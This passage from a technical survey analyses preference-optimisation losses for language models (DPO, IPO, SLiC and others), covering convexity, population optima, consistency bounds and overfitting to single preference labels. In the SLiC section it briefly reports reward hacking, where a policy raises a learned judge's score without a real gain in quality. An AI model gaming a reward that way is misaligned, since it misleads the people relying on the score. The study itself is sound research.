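The second step of the proof fails when the policy class is too small, as in the one-parameter example of Gopalan and colleagues. Training a network also rarely reaches a global minimum. Tang and colleagues themselves warn that arguments based on global minimisation may not hold in practice, especially arguments about how close the policy stays to its reference.

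### Convex in what?

The five convex losses are convex in the scaled margin. Whether they are also convex in the policy's parameters depends on how those parameters define the policy.

In a tabular policy, every response to a prompt has its own adjustable number, a logit s(y), and its probability is e^(s(y)) divided by the sum of e^(s) over all responses. That sum is the same for both members of a pair, so it cancels:

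log π(y_w) − log π(y_l) = s(y_w) − s(y_l)

The scaled margin is therefore β times a difference of two logits, minus a constant that depends on the reference. Since this expression is affine in the logits, applying a convex function to it gives a convex function of the logits, and averaging over pairs preserves convexity. For the same reason, the loss is convex in the weights of a log-linear policy.

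Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use this to prove that IPO has a unique solution in the tabular case. Apart from linear and constant terms, the loss is a weighted sum of squared differences between logits, (s(y) − s(y′))². Adding the same number to every logit is the only change that preserves all the differences, and it doesn't change the policy. The proof requires the behaviour and reference policies to give positive probability to the same responses. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) likewise turns IPO with known preference probabilities into a convex optimisation problem.

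Convexity alone guarantees less than this. It ensures that any local minimum is global, but in the two-response example the hinge loss can have many minima and the logistic loss may have none.

A neural network loses even the guarantee about local minima, as a model with two weights shows. Suppose the scaled margin is the product of the weights a and b, as when a signal passes through two layers in turn. The IPO loss for one pair is then (ab − 1)², which is 0 at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1, but 1 halfway between them, at a = b = 0. A convex function cannot rise between two of its minima, so the loss is not convex in a and b. The same is true of the other losses. The logistic loss, for example, is 0.31 at both outer points and 0.69 at the midpoint.

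Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, recover convexity by training far less of the model. They freeze the language model, add a small network on top, and in the final stage train only that network's last layer. The loss is then that of a logistic regression, so standard algorithms can find its global minimum. However, this guarantee covers only a classifier that predicts the probability that one response beats another, not a policy that writes responses.

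### Where the hinge came from

SLiC did not begin as a member of this family. The original method adjusted a model's probabilities for its own outputs according to how closely each output resembled a human-written text. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, replaced this similarity measure with human preferences. Their loss for one example is

max(0, δ − log π_θ(y_w | x) + log π_θ(y_l | x)) − λ log π_θ(y_target | x)

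The first term is a hinge loss that doesn't use a reference policy. It reaches zero once the log probability of the preferred response exceeds that of the rejected one by δ, which Zhao and colleagues set to 1. The second term is a cross-entropy loss, as in supervised fine-tuning, on either a human-written answer or the best of the model's own samples. It encourages the policy to stay near the fine-tuned model, much as a KL penalty would, but doesn't require a second copy of the model in memory. In *RainbowPO*'s (2024) classification, the reference policy enters the loss only through this term.

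Leaving the reference policy out of the hinge loss changes which pairs affect training. Suppose the reference policy makes the preferred response 100 times as likely as the rejected one. With δ = 1, the original hinge loss, which omits the reference, is already zero, so the pair has no effect. GPO's hinge loss with β = 1 raises the ratio of their probabilities until it is about 272. If the reference policy instead makes the rejected response 100 times as likely as the preferred one, the original loss raises the ratio 272-fold, until the preferred response is 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one. GPO's loss reaches zero after a 2.7-fold increase, when the rejected response is still 37 times as likely as the preferred one.

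Zhao and colleagues tested SLiC-HF on summaries of Reddit posts, with a T5 model of 770 million parameters. An 11-billion-parameter ranking model, trained on human comparisons, judged the results against human-written summaries:

| Training | Words per summary | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 23.6 | 44.96% |
| Further fine-tuning on preferred summaries | 31.2 | 51.65% |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 41.0 | 82.92% |
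| SLiC-HF, ranked samples | 38.0 | 86.21% |

The direct version trains on the human comparisons of summaries from other models. For the ranked version, the fine-tuned model generated eight summaries of each post and the ranking model compared them in a knockout tournament, which produced seven training pairs. Further fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone gained less than 7 points, so most of the direct version's improvement seems to depend on the contrast with the rejected ones.

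The ranking model agreed with human choices only 73% of the time, and it labelled the training pairs for the ranked version, which gave that version an advantage. Human raters still supported the overall result. They saw four summaries of each of 100 posts and picked the one from a ranked version of SLiC-HF 73% of the time and the human-written one 13% of the time. They also preferred SLiC-HF to an earlier 6-billion-parameter PPO model by 66% to 34%, but SLiC-HF's summaries were longer, and the two models performed similarly after controlling for length.

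Length was a larger problem for the direct version. Its loss fell as expected, but its summaries kept getting longer. The 82.92% comes from a checkpoint that the ranking model selected before the summaries had grown too long. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the cause was training on other models' summaries, since the ranked version converged.

Liu and colleagues put the reference policy into the hinge, which produced the version that GPO lists as SLiC. They compared it with the original hinge, again on a 770-million-parameter T5 model, and measured win rates against the target texts from fine-tuning. These are the results for direct training on human comparisons:

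| Task | Judge | Hinge without reference | Hinge with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Ranking model | 86.92% | 83.93% |
| Reddit summaries | Larger reward model | 79.76% | 76.43% |
| Reddit summaries | Prompted PaLM 2-L | 60.54% | 66.63% |
| Dialogue | Ranking model | 35.95% | 49.55% |
| Dialogue | Larger reward model | 27.56% | 37.23% |
| Dialogue | Prompted PaLM 2-L | 15.69% | 22.89% |

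In dialogue, the hinge with the reference did better than the original hinge under all three judges. On summaries, the original hinge did better under the two judges trained on human comparisons, while the hinge with the reference did better under PaLM 2-L, a general language model given only instructions and a few examples. Liu and colleagues interpret the high ranking-model scores as reward hacking, in which a policy raises a learned score without a matching gain in quality. When the training pairs were sampled from the fine-tuned model, the PaLM 2-L gap on summaries shrank from about 6 points to about 1.

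The cross-entropy term made little difference in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The PaLM 2-L win rate on summaries stayed between 67.3% and 67.8% as λ rose from 0 to 500, so they dropped the term. GPO also leaves it out. These runs used pairs sampled from the fine-tuned model, so they don't show whether the term would help in direct training, where Zhao and colleagues found that the summaries kept getting longer.

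## Which policy would each loss reach with unlimited data?

The equivalence theorem matches each offline loss with a reward model trained on the same function f, but it does not determine what that model learns. The clearest case is the population optimum, the policy that minimises a loss when the preference probabilities are known exactly and the policy can be any distribution over responses. This excludes errors caused by too small a network.

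### One pair of responses

Suppose a fraction p of raters prefer y₁ to y₂. With y₁ counted as the preferred response, the expected loss is p f(u) + (1 − p) f(−u). For a smooth f, its slope is zero when

p f′(u) = (1 − p) f′(−u)

The logistic loss has f′(u) = −σ(−u), so the condition becomes p σ(−u) = (1 − p) σ(u). Since σ(u) / σ(−u) = e^u, the optimum is u = log [p / (1 − p)], the log-odds of the preference. The Savage loss has the same optimum, because its expected loss is smallest when σ(u) = p. For the exponential loss, the condition is p e^(−u) = (1 − p) e^u, so the optimum is half the log-odds.

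For the squared loss, the optimal u satisfies p(u − 1) + (1 − p)(u + 1) = 0, so u = 2p − 1. This value lies between −1 and 1, where the truncated quadratic loss is identical to the squared loss, so both losses have the same optimum.

Between −1 and 1, the expected hinge loss is the straight line 1 − (2p − 1)u. It falls towards the majority's choice and starts rising at the end of the interval, so the optimum is 1 if p is above one half and −1 if p is below it. If raters split evenly, every u from −1 to 1 is optimal.

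| Loss | Optimal u | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO), Savage | log [p / (1 − p)] | 0.41 | 1.39 | 4.60 |
| Exponential | ½ log [p / (1 − p)] | 0.20 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Squared (IPO), truncated quadratic | 2p − 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | sign of 2p − 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If β = 1 and the reference policy gives each response a probability of 0.5, the optimal policy gives y₁ a probability of σ(u). When raters prefer y₁ with probability p = 0.8, this is 0.80 for DPO, 0.73 for SLiC, 0.67 for the exponential loss and 0.65 for IPO. At p = 0.6, SLiC still gives 0.73 but DPO gives 0.60, so which of the two moves the policy further from the reference depends on how much raters agree.

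A smaller β widens the differences between the losses, because the margin is u/β. With β = 0.1 and p = 0.8, DPO multiplies the odds of y₁ against y₂ by about a million, SLiC by 22,000, the exponential loss by 1,000 and IPO by 400.

The optimal margins also differ in how much information they keep about the raters' preferences. We can recover p from DPO's scaled margin u as σ(u), and from IPO's as (1 + u)/2. SLiC's margin shows only which response the majority preferred, so a 51% majority and a 99% majority lead to the same policy. However, the optimal scaled margin never exceeds 1 for SLiC or IPO, whereas DPO's is the log-odds of p, which grows without limit as p approaches 1. This is why DPO overfits single labels.

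### Why margins have to add up

Each response y has one implicit reward, s(y), so for three responses A, B and C, the scaled margin between A and C must equal the scaled margin between A and B plus the scaled margin between B and C.

Suppose raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for A, B and C, and the behaviour policy μ draws both members of each pair independently and uniformly from the three. (If it draws the same response twice, the win probability is 0.5.) The last column gives the differences that minimise the squared loss:

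| Pair | p | Log-odds | 2p − 1 | Best fit with squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.731 | 1 | 0.462 | 0.408 |
| B and C | 0.731 | 1 | 0.462 | 0.408 |
| A and C | 0.881 | 2 | 0.762 | 0.816 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds are differences of rewards, so they add up across the three pairs. The logistic loss can therefore reach its optimum for all three pairs at once, and it recovers the rewards up to a constant. The exponential loss recovers half of each reward, so its optimal policy is the one DPO would reach with twice the β.

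The values of 2p − 1 don't add up (0.462 + 0.462 is not 0.762), so the squared loss has to compromise. The best compromise depends on each response's average win rate against μ:

w(y) = E[p(y, y′)], with y′ drawn from μ

Here p(y, y′) is the probability that a rater prefers y to y′. The optimal scores are 2w(y) plus a constant. Tang and colleagues point out that the squared loss recovers the average win rate without assuming anything about the raters, though their statement omits the factor of 2 that the scaled margin requires. In the example, the average win rates are 0.704, 0.5 and 0.296. With β = 1 and a reference of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), IPO reaches the policy (0.635, 0.253, 0.112), while DPO reaches (0.784, 0.173, 0.042).

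The hinge loss keeps little of the spacing between rewards. Its optimal scores in this example are 1, 0 and −1, which match the true rewards only by coincidence, because rewards of 2, 0 and −2 give the same scores. With rewards of 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the optimum is no longer unique. A must score 1 more than C, but B can have any score from C's to A's.

### The objective behind IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues arrived at IPO from a different direction. They wanted an objective written in terms of preferences, with no reward function, and proposed maximising

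E[Ψ(p(y, y′))] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y comes from the policy π and y′ from μ. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function of a probability. They call the general method ΨPO.

For a fixed Ψ, this is the ordinary KL-regularised objective with the reward g(y) = E[Ψ(p(y, y′))], averaged over y′ from μ. The solution therefore has the familiar form:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/τ)

If the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO corresponds to ΨPO with the logit function, Ψ(p) = log [p / (1 − p)]. Then Ψ(p(y, y′)) = r(y) − r(y′), and averaging over y′ gives r(y) minus a constant. ΨPO with this Ψ, two-stage RLHF and DPO therefore have the same optimal policy.

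IPO uses the identity function, Ψ(p) = p, which makes g(y) the average win rate w(y). Raising a win probability from 0.98 to 0.99 then increases Ψ by the same amount as raising it from 0.50 to 0.51, whereas under the logit the increase is about 18 times as large. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider the logit's emphasis on near-certain preferences undesirable, and prefer a bounded Ψ because the KL penalty then keeps its influence however strong the preferences are.

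### Do DPO and IPO rank responses differently?

When the Bradley–Terry model fails, DPO no longer optimises the logit version of ΨPO. Setting the derivative of DPO's expected loss with respect to one score s(y) to zero gives

E[σ(s(y) − s(y′))] = w(y), with y′ drawn from μ

The left side is the average win rate that the implicit rewards predict for y, so at the optimum every response's predicted average equals its true one. Since the left side rises with s(y), DPO gives higher scores to responses with higher average win rates. IPO does the same, so the two losses put the implicit rewards in the same order and differ only in the spacing. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) cites work in social choice theory that likens DPO to a Borda count, a voting rule that in effect ranks candidates by their average result in pairwise contests.

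The logit version of ΨPO averages log-odds instead, and a single lopsided pair can dominate that average. Suppose raters prefer C to A 60% of the time, C to B 85% of the time and A to B 99% of the time:

| Response | Average win rate | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.63 | 1.40 |
| B | 0.22 | −2.11 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.71 |

C beats both A and B and has the highest average win rate, so DPO and IPO give it the highest implicit reward. The logit version of ΨPO favours A because A almost always beats B.

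Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute this kind of distortion to DPO itself. In an experiment with four responses and a uniform reference, they report that DPO favoured y₁, which beats y₂ 99% of the time, while IPO favoured y₄, which beats each of the others 75% of the time. Under their published preference table, however, DPO should also favour y₄ at the population optimum, because the average win rate is 0.69 for y₄ and 0.50 for y₁. Even average log-odds would put y₄ first. The reported difference must have another cause, such as the sampled data, the training run or a misprint in the table.

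### From the objective to the IPO loss

IPO's objective could be optimised with reinforcement learning, using w(y) as the reward, but that would require estimating w and sampling from the policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues avoid both. Write a(y) for log [π(y) / π_ref(y)], so the margin of a pair is ρ(y, y′) = a(y) − a(y′). For the optimal policy, the closed-form solution gives

ρ(y, y′) = [w(y) − w(y′)] / τ

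Only the optimal policy satisfies this equation for every pair, so a natural loss is the average squared error, with both responses drawn from μ:

L(π) = E[(ρ(y, y′) − [w(y) − w(y′)] / τ)²]

The dataset doesn't contain average win rates. It contains a label I for each pair, equal to 1 if the rater preferred y and 0 otherwise. The second step is to put the label in place of the difference in win rates:

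E[(ρ(y, y′) − I/τ)²]

Averaged over all pairs, the two losses differ only by a constant, even though their targets can differ for a single pair. In the Bradley–Terry example, the average label for A and B is 0.73, while the difference between their average win rates is 0.20. Both losses contain ρ², and the terms without ρ don't depend on the policy, so any policy-dependent difference could only come from the average product of ρ and its target.

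With win rates as the target, and leaving out the common factor 1/τ, this product is

E[(a(y) − a(y′))(w(y) − w(y′))] = 2E[a(y)w(y)] − 2E[a(y)]E[w(y)] = E[a(y)(2w(y) − 1)]

The last step holds because the average of w over μ is one half. With labels as the target, a(y) contributes E[a(y)w(y)] and −a(y′) contributes −E[a(y′)(1 − w(y′))]. Since y and y′ have the same distribution, these also add up to E[a(y)(2w(y) − 1)].

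The argument requires both responses to be drawn independently from the same distribution. Datasets that pair a strong model's response with a weak model's, such as the one Olmo 3's developers built, don't meet this condition. Training on them still minimises a squared loss, but the resulting policy may not maximise the average win rate minus the KL penalty.

The last step uses each record twice, once in each order, which reduces the variance of the estimate. In one order the margin is ρ and the label is 1. In the other the margin is −ρ and the label is 0. Averaging the two squared errors gives

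½[(ρ − 1/τ)² + ρ²] = (ρ − 1/(2τ))² + constant

This is the IPO loss. Its target is 1/(2τ) for every record, but with unlimited data the learned margin still reflects the strength of preferences, because a pair on which raters disagree appears in both orders and the opposing targets partly cancel. If 80% of raters prefer y₁, the average target for y₁'s margin is 0.8/(2τ) − 0.2/(2τ) = 0.3/τ. With β = 2τ, this is the scaled margin of 0.6 in the first table.

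L is never negative and equals zero at π*, so π* is a global minimum. If μ and the reference policy cover the same responses, it is the only one, by the convexity argument for tabular policies.

The choice of μ affects the optimum even with full coverage, because w is an average over μ. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* shows that the optimum becomes a Nash equilibrium when the pairs come from the current policy instead of μ.

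### Preferences that no score can reproduce

Wills and colleagues measure how far preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model. Let f*(y, y′) be the log-odds that raters prefer y to y′. For three responses, they define the curl as the sum of the log-odds around the triangle:

f*(y₁, y₂) + f*(y₂, y₃) + f*(y₃, y₁)

If the log-odds are differences of scores, each score appears in the curl once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the curl is zero. Conversely, if the curl is zero for every triangle, fixing any response y₀ and setting s(y) = f*(y, y₀) gives the scores. Wills and colleagues define the triangle-curl as the average squared curl over three independent draws of a response. This average is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

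Preferences can have a nonzero curl without being cyclic. Suppose 80% of raters prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C and 80% prefer A to C. The ranking is consistent, but the curl is log 4 + log 4 − log 4, or about 1.39. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two preferences would imply that 94% of raters prefer A to C.

A preference cycle is the extreme case. Suppose 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. Every response has the same average win rate, so both DPO and IPO give all three the same score, and the optimal policy is the reference policy. The expected logistic loss per pair is log 2, or 0.693. A predictor that could set each pair's margin separately would reach 0.611. The difference, about 0.082, is excess logistic risk that no set of scores can reduce.

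In this cycle, the total hinge loss is the same for any scores that lie within 1 of each other, because the three margins sum to zero. Within that range, a policy that favours A has the same loss as one that favours B or one that stays at the reference, where all scores are equal.

For the logistic loss, Wills and colleagues bound the excess risk of the best available scores by

⅛ × (error in approximating the best-fitting scores) + (triangle-curl) / 24

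The approximation error is a mean squared error in the score differences, and a larger network can reduce it. The curl term depends only on the raters. A lower bound proportional to the triangle-curl also holds if the probabilities of both the raters and the model stay a fixed distance from 0 and 1.

In the 70% cycle, the triangle-curl is about 1.44, including draws that repeat a response, which have no curl. Including these draws in the risk as well lowers the excess from 0.082 to 0.055, between the lower bound of about 0.022 and the upper bound of 0.060. With finite data, the upper bound gains a term for the flexibility of the network class and another that shrinks as 1/√n for n comparisons, but the curl term remains however large n is.

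The size of this problem in real preference datasets is unknown. Wills and colleagues leave an estimator of the triangle-curl to future work. Their analysis also excludes pairs on which all raters agree, because the log-odds for those pairs would be infinite.

### What a low loss guarantees

Wills and colleagues also ask what a low logistic loss implies about the policy's choices, which they measure with contextual preference accuracy. A policy is correct on a comparison if it gives the preferred response higher odds against the other response than the reference does, and half correct if the odds are unchanged. The best possible accuracy is the average of max(p, 1 − p), since even a perfect predictor disagrees with the minority.

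Two standard results about the logistic loss apply here. The first is Bayes consistency, which here means that a predictor with the lowest expected loss also has the highest accuracy. The second is a calibration bound, which also covers predictors that fall short of the minimum:

accuracy gap ≤ √2 × √(excess logistic risk)

The proof starts with one pair, whose predicted probability is q = σ(u). If the policy orders the pair wrongly, it loses |2p − 1| in accuracy. In that case, p and q lie on opposite sides of one half, so the lost accuracy is at most 2|p − q|. The pair's excess logistic risk is the KL divergence between Bernoulli distributions with probabilities p and q, and Pinsker's inequality limits |p − q| to the square root of half that divergence. Combining these two inequalities gives the bound for one pair, and averaging over pairs preserves it because the square root is concave.

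An excess risk of 0.005 therefore guarantees an accuracy within 10 percentage points of the best possible. To halve that margin, the excess risk must fall to a quarter of its value.

Consistency holds for predictors that can treat each pair separately, but a policy can't do this. In the 70% cycle, the scores that minimise the logistic loss are all equal, so the accuracy is 50%. Ranking A slightly above B and B slightly above C would barely raise the loss, and it would get two of the three majorities right, for an accuracy of 56.7%. The calibration bound still holds, but it allows a gap of about 41 points when the actual gap is 20.

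High accuracy also does not guarantee that the policy favours the preferred response. If training moves the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50, the comparison counts as correct, although the policy still strongly favours the rejected response. Both responses may have become less likely, too. Accuracy covers only responses from the comparison distribution, so Wills and colleagues do not treat it as a measure of the quality of generated text.

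### Does consistency require a margin?

Mohri and Zhong reach a more pessimistic conclusion about the same kind of loss. They compare a model with the best model in a restricted class, such as a family of neural networks, and ask whether a small gap in loss implies a small gap in ranking error (the share of pairs in the wrong order). They prove that no such guarantee can hold for every distribution of preferences if the class meets three conditions:

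- For any given pair, some model in the class orders it correctly.
- For some pairs, such as near-synonyms, every model gives almost the same score to both responses.
- The class includes a model that scores every response as zero.

The proof uses a dataset with one such pair, on which all raters agree. Suppose no model can separate the two responses by a scaled margin of more than 0.001. The best model orders the pair correctly, but its logistic loss is only 0.0005 lower than that of a model that scores both responses equally. If the tie goes to the wrong response, the equal-score model has a ranking error of 100%. Making the two responses more similar shrinks the difference in loss towards zero without changing the difference in ranking error.

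This is consistent with the calibration bound, because Wills and colleagues measure excess risk against a predictor that can choose any margin. Compared with that predictor, the equal-score model has an excess risk of 0.69, which is large enough for the bound to allow any ranking error. Mohri and Zhong's result concerns the worst possible distribution, so it doesn't show that DPO usually ranks ordinary pairs badly.

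Requiring a minimum margin restores a guarantee. If every model in the class separates every pair by a scaled margin of at least γ, and the class can reach exactly γ in either direction, the excess ranking error under DPO is at most the excess loss divided by γ, apart from corrections for what the class can't represent. For example, an excess loss of 0.1 with γ = 2 allows at most 5 percentage points of extra ranking error before those corrections. But a network whose scores vary continuously with the prompt can't meet this requirement if its ranking of two responses ever reverses as the prompt changes, because the margin would have to pass through zero.

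Their practical alternative builds the requirement into the loss by replacing f(u) with f(u − γ). With the logistic loss, this changes the optimal policy. At γ = 1 and p = 0.8, the optimal scaled margin rises from 1.39 to 2.15, so the implicit rewards no longer equal the Bradley–Terry rewards. With the exponential loss, the optimal policy stays the same, because e^(−(u − γ)) = e^γ · e^(−u) and multiplying the loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum.

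The guarantee for the shifted loss is weaker than Mohri and Zhong's claim that a margin restores consistency. The excess ranking error is at most the excess shifted loss divided by f(−γ), plus an approximation gap. In the near-synonym example, no model can reach the required margin, so the gap is close to 1 and the bound again does not limit the ranking error. Disagreement among raters also keeps the gap above zero. For a pair with p = 0.8 and an unrestricted model, the gap is about 0.52 without a shift and 0.45 with γ = 1, and it approaches 0.2 as γ grows.

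Mohri and Zhong also let the required margin vary with the distance between the two responses, so near-synonyms need only a small margin. The distance can be measured, for example, by comparing the responses' embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). Their theorem for this case has the same structure, with its own approximation gap. It applies to a loss that divides each pair's term by the value of f at minus that pair's margin. The method they derive from it, SA-DPO, omits this division, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly. The theorems also don't cover IPO, which Mohri and Zhong describe as having a built-in margin, because they require a loss that never increases and IPO's squared loss rises beyond u = 1.

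The experiments favour variable margins. Mohri and Zhong trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback five times with each method. On test pairs whose responses differed more than the median, SA-DPO ranked 79.0% correctly and DPO 76.6%. On the most similar fifth of the pairs, the figures were 70.0% and 59.0%. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-7B, an automatic judge preferred SA-DPO's responses to DPO's 58.5% of the time.

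## Why do some of the losses overfit preference labels?

Finding the population optimum requires knowing the exact share of raters who prefer each response. Most preference datasets contain only one label per pair, so every preference in them looks unanimous. With the logistic loss, a unanimous pair has no finite optimal margin, so training can keep widening the margin for as long as it runs.

### One label looks like certainty

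When every rater prefers y₁ to y₂, DPO's optimal margin is infinite, so the optimal policy gives y₂ a probability of zero. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that this holds for every β. The Bradley–Terry model can produce a probability of 1 only with an infinite reward difference, while the KL penalty stays finite. If the reference gives each of two responses a probability of 0.5, moving all the probability to one of them adds a penalty of only β log 2.

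Small samples of raters are often unanimous, even though raters as a whole rarely are. Suppose 80% of raters prefer y₁, so that DPO's optimal scaled margin with unlimited data is 1.39. Five raters will all choose y₁ about 33% of the time, and the optimal margin for those labels is infinite. With only one rater, the optimal margin is always infinite, and there is a 20% chance that it favours y₂.

β does still affect a training run that stops before the limit, since a smaller β turns the same u into a larger margin.

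With more than two responses, the logistic loss has no minimum if the responses can be split into two groups, one of which wins every recorded comparison with the other. Raising all the scores in the winning group by the same amount then always lowers the loss. In language-model data, many responses appear in only one pair, and any such pair meets this condition by itself.

### Three responses and three labels

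Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrated the problem with three responses, no prompt and a uniform reference policy. The dataset had one label for each pair: y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, and y₁ beats y₃. They gave the policy one adjustable logit per response, trained it for 18,000 steps and repeated each setting ten times.

With the logistic loss, all three margins can grow together, so the policy tends to (1, 0, 0), which puts all the probability on the first response. DPO ended at this policy at every regularisation strength tested.

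The squared loss behaves differently. Let a be the scaled margin between y₁ and y₂, and b the one between y₂ and y₃. The margin between y₁ and y₃ must then be a + b, and the total loss is

(a − 1)² + (b − 1)² + (a + b − 1)²

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives 2a + b = 2 and a + 2b = 2, so a = b = 2/3. The three targets of 1 conflict, and the optimum undershoots two of them and overshoots the third. These are the results for all six losses with β = 1:

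| Loss | Scaled margins (y₁ over y₂, y₂ over y₃, y₁ over y₃) | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, exponential, Savage | Grow without limit | Tends to (1, 0, 0) |
| Hinge, truncated quadratic | 1, 1, 2 | (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) |
| Squared | 2/3, 2/3, 4/3 | (0.56, 0.29, 0.15) |

Tang and colleagues ran the same experiment with all six losses and found the same division. Policies trained with the logistic, exponential and Savage losses converged to y₁, while those trained with the other three stayed closer to the reference policy.

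Only the squared loss has a unique minimum here. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses also have minima arbitrarily close to (1, 0, 0). For these two losses, the table shows the solution reached by small gradient steps from the reference.

For the squared loss, β controls the distance from the reference, as intended. With β = 10, the policy is (0.36, 0.33, 0.31), and with β = 0.1, the probability of y₁ is about 99.9%.

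If a response never wins a comparison, DPO drives its probability to zero. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues expect this to be much more common in real data, where there are many possible responses and most of those in the dataset appear rarely. The dataset they print for this case can't produce the effect because it only compares y₁ with y₂, with each winning once, and never includes y₃. Adding one comparison in which y₃ loses to y₁ does produce it. Under the logistic loss, the probabilities of (y₁, y₂, y₃) then tend to (0.5, 0.5, 0), while under the squared loss with β = 1 they stop at (0.42, 0.42, 0.16).

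### Which losses stop?

Tang and colleagues explain the division by the tail of each loss, meaning its slope at large positive margins. The slope stays negative for the losses that converged to y₁, and is zero or positive beyond u = 1 for the other three. (The paper prints the condition for these three losses as f′ ≤ 0, but the argument needs f′ ≥ 0, since a negative slope would increase the margin further.)

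Support vector machines and logistic regression differ in the same way. When a boundary can separate the two classes perfectly, the two methods find similar boundaries, but logistic regression keeps increasing the size of its predictions.

With plain gradient descent on a single pair, u grows slowly, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. Getting from u = 5 to u = 10 takes about 140 times as many steps as getting to u = 5. The bandit experiment used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient, which speeds up this late growth.

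Tang and colleagues add that preferences are almost never deterministic in practice, and that the logistic, exponential and Savage losses then behave reasonably well. Raters do disagree, but a pair with p = 0.8 and only one label gives the same gradient as a pair on which everyone agrees. Disagreement among raters limits overfitting if the network treats similar pairs alike, because it then averages over their labels, which will usually conflict somewhere. A network that can memorise individual pairs can still fit every label with a large margin.

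### Does a separate reward model help?

RLHF usually fits its reward model to the same labels with the same logistic loss, so in principle it has the same weakness. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it suffers less in practice because the reward model is underfitted. Infinite rewards would fit unanimous labels best, but regularisation keeps the fitted rewards finite, so the KL penalty can still limit the policy. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

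A small calculation supports the argument, but shows that the protection against overfitting comes from regularisation, which doesn't require a second network. For a pair with one label, adding the penalty (λ/2)r² to the logistic loss, where r is the reward difference, moves the optimum from infinity to r ≈ 1.63 when λ = 0.1. If the reference is uniform over the two responses, the second stage then gives the preferred one a probability of 0.84 with β = 1 and 0.54 with β = 10, so β affects the policy again. Adding (λ/2)u² to the DPO loss gives the same two policies. Without regularisation, a reward model trained to convergence would tend towards the same infinite differences as DPO.

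Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues say they observe the underfitting in practice, but their experiments compare only DPO and IPO, so they don't show how much of RLHF's robustness the underfitting explains. Sample efficiency may also contribute, since Shi and colleagues found that ordinary reward models outperformed DPO's implicit rewards when data were scarce.

*Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) keeps the reward model but replaces reinforcement learning with reward model distillation, which trains the policy offline to reproduce the reward model's scores. On a sufficiently diverse set of unlabelled responses, this has the same solution as the RLHF objective. The method still needs a reliable reward model, which has to be trained on the same noisy preferences.

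### Stopping early

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a standard way to limit overfitting. Developers set some pairs aside, measure the loss on them during training and stop when it starts to rise.

Held-out loss is a better signal of this overfitting than accuracy. If the policy orders 75% of the held-out pairs correctly and all its scaled margins have the same size, the held-out logistic loss is lowest, at 0.56, when that size is log 3 (about 1.10). If the margins grow to 10 while the ordering stays the same, the accuracy is still 75% but the loss rises to 2.5, because each wrongly ordered pair has a loss of about 10.

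The number of epochs (passes through the dataset) also matters. During the first epoch, every label is new to the model, so if the pairs are in random order, each gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population loss. For a pair with p = 0.8, that loss has its minimum at a finite margin. From the second epoch onwards, the model trains on labels it has already seen, and the updates start to push it towards the infinite margins that minimise the loss on the finite dataset. Training for a single epoch is therefore a form of early stopping, although it can't correct a wrong label.

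Early stopping ends training on all pairs at once, when easy pairs may already have excessive margins and harder ones still need training. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) describes evidence that easy pairs do best with a high β and hard pairs with a low one, which supports setting β separately for each pair. With the logistic loss, a higher β makes the gradient fade at a smaller margin but does not make the optimum finite.

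### Losses with a finite target

IPO makes the optimum finite by changing the loss. For two responses with a uniform reference and p = 1, its optimal policy gives the preferred response a probability of σ(1/β), which is 0.73 for β = 1 and 0.52 for β = 10. Under DPO, the optimal probability is 1 for both values of β.

IPO can still overfit, but only by a limited amount. When 80% of raters prefer y₁, the optimal scaled margin with unlimited data is 0.6. With only one label, it is 1 if the rater agreed with the majority and −1 otherwise. IPO's target margin is 1/β, so it is finite but can be large when β is small.

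Label smoothing gives the logistic loss a finite target too. Instead of treating a label as certain, it assumes a probability ε that the label is wrong. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed this in 2023 as conservative DPO (cDPO). Writing ℓ(u) for the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−u)), the cDPO loss is

(1 − ε) ℓ(u) + ε ℓ(−u) = ℓ(u) + εu

The two sides are equal because ℓ(−u) = ℓ(u) + u. The slope is −σ(−u) + ε, which is zero when σ(−u) = ε. The target is therefore

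u = log [(1 − ε) / ε]

cDPO assumes that each preference label is wrong with probability ε, and its loss is lowest at a target margin of log((1 − ε)/ε). The target is 4.60 for ε = 0.01, 2.20 for ε = 0.1 and 0.85 for ε = 0.3. An ε of about 0.27 gives a target of 1, the same as IPO's. Beyond the target, the loss has a positive slope, so training reduces the margin, as with IPO. In the three-response bandit with β = 1 and ε = 0.1, cDPO reaches the policy (0.81, 0.16, 0.03) instead of (1, 0, 0).

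### Correcting for wrong labels

Smoothing treats label errors as a reason for caution. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, try to undo the errors instead. They assume that each label is the opposite of the true preference with a known probability ε below one half, whatever the pair. The exact loss under this assumption is

−log [(1 − ε) σ(u) + ε σ(−u)]

As they show, the cDPO loss is an upper bound on it.

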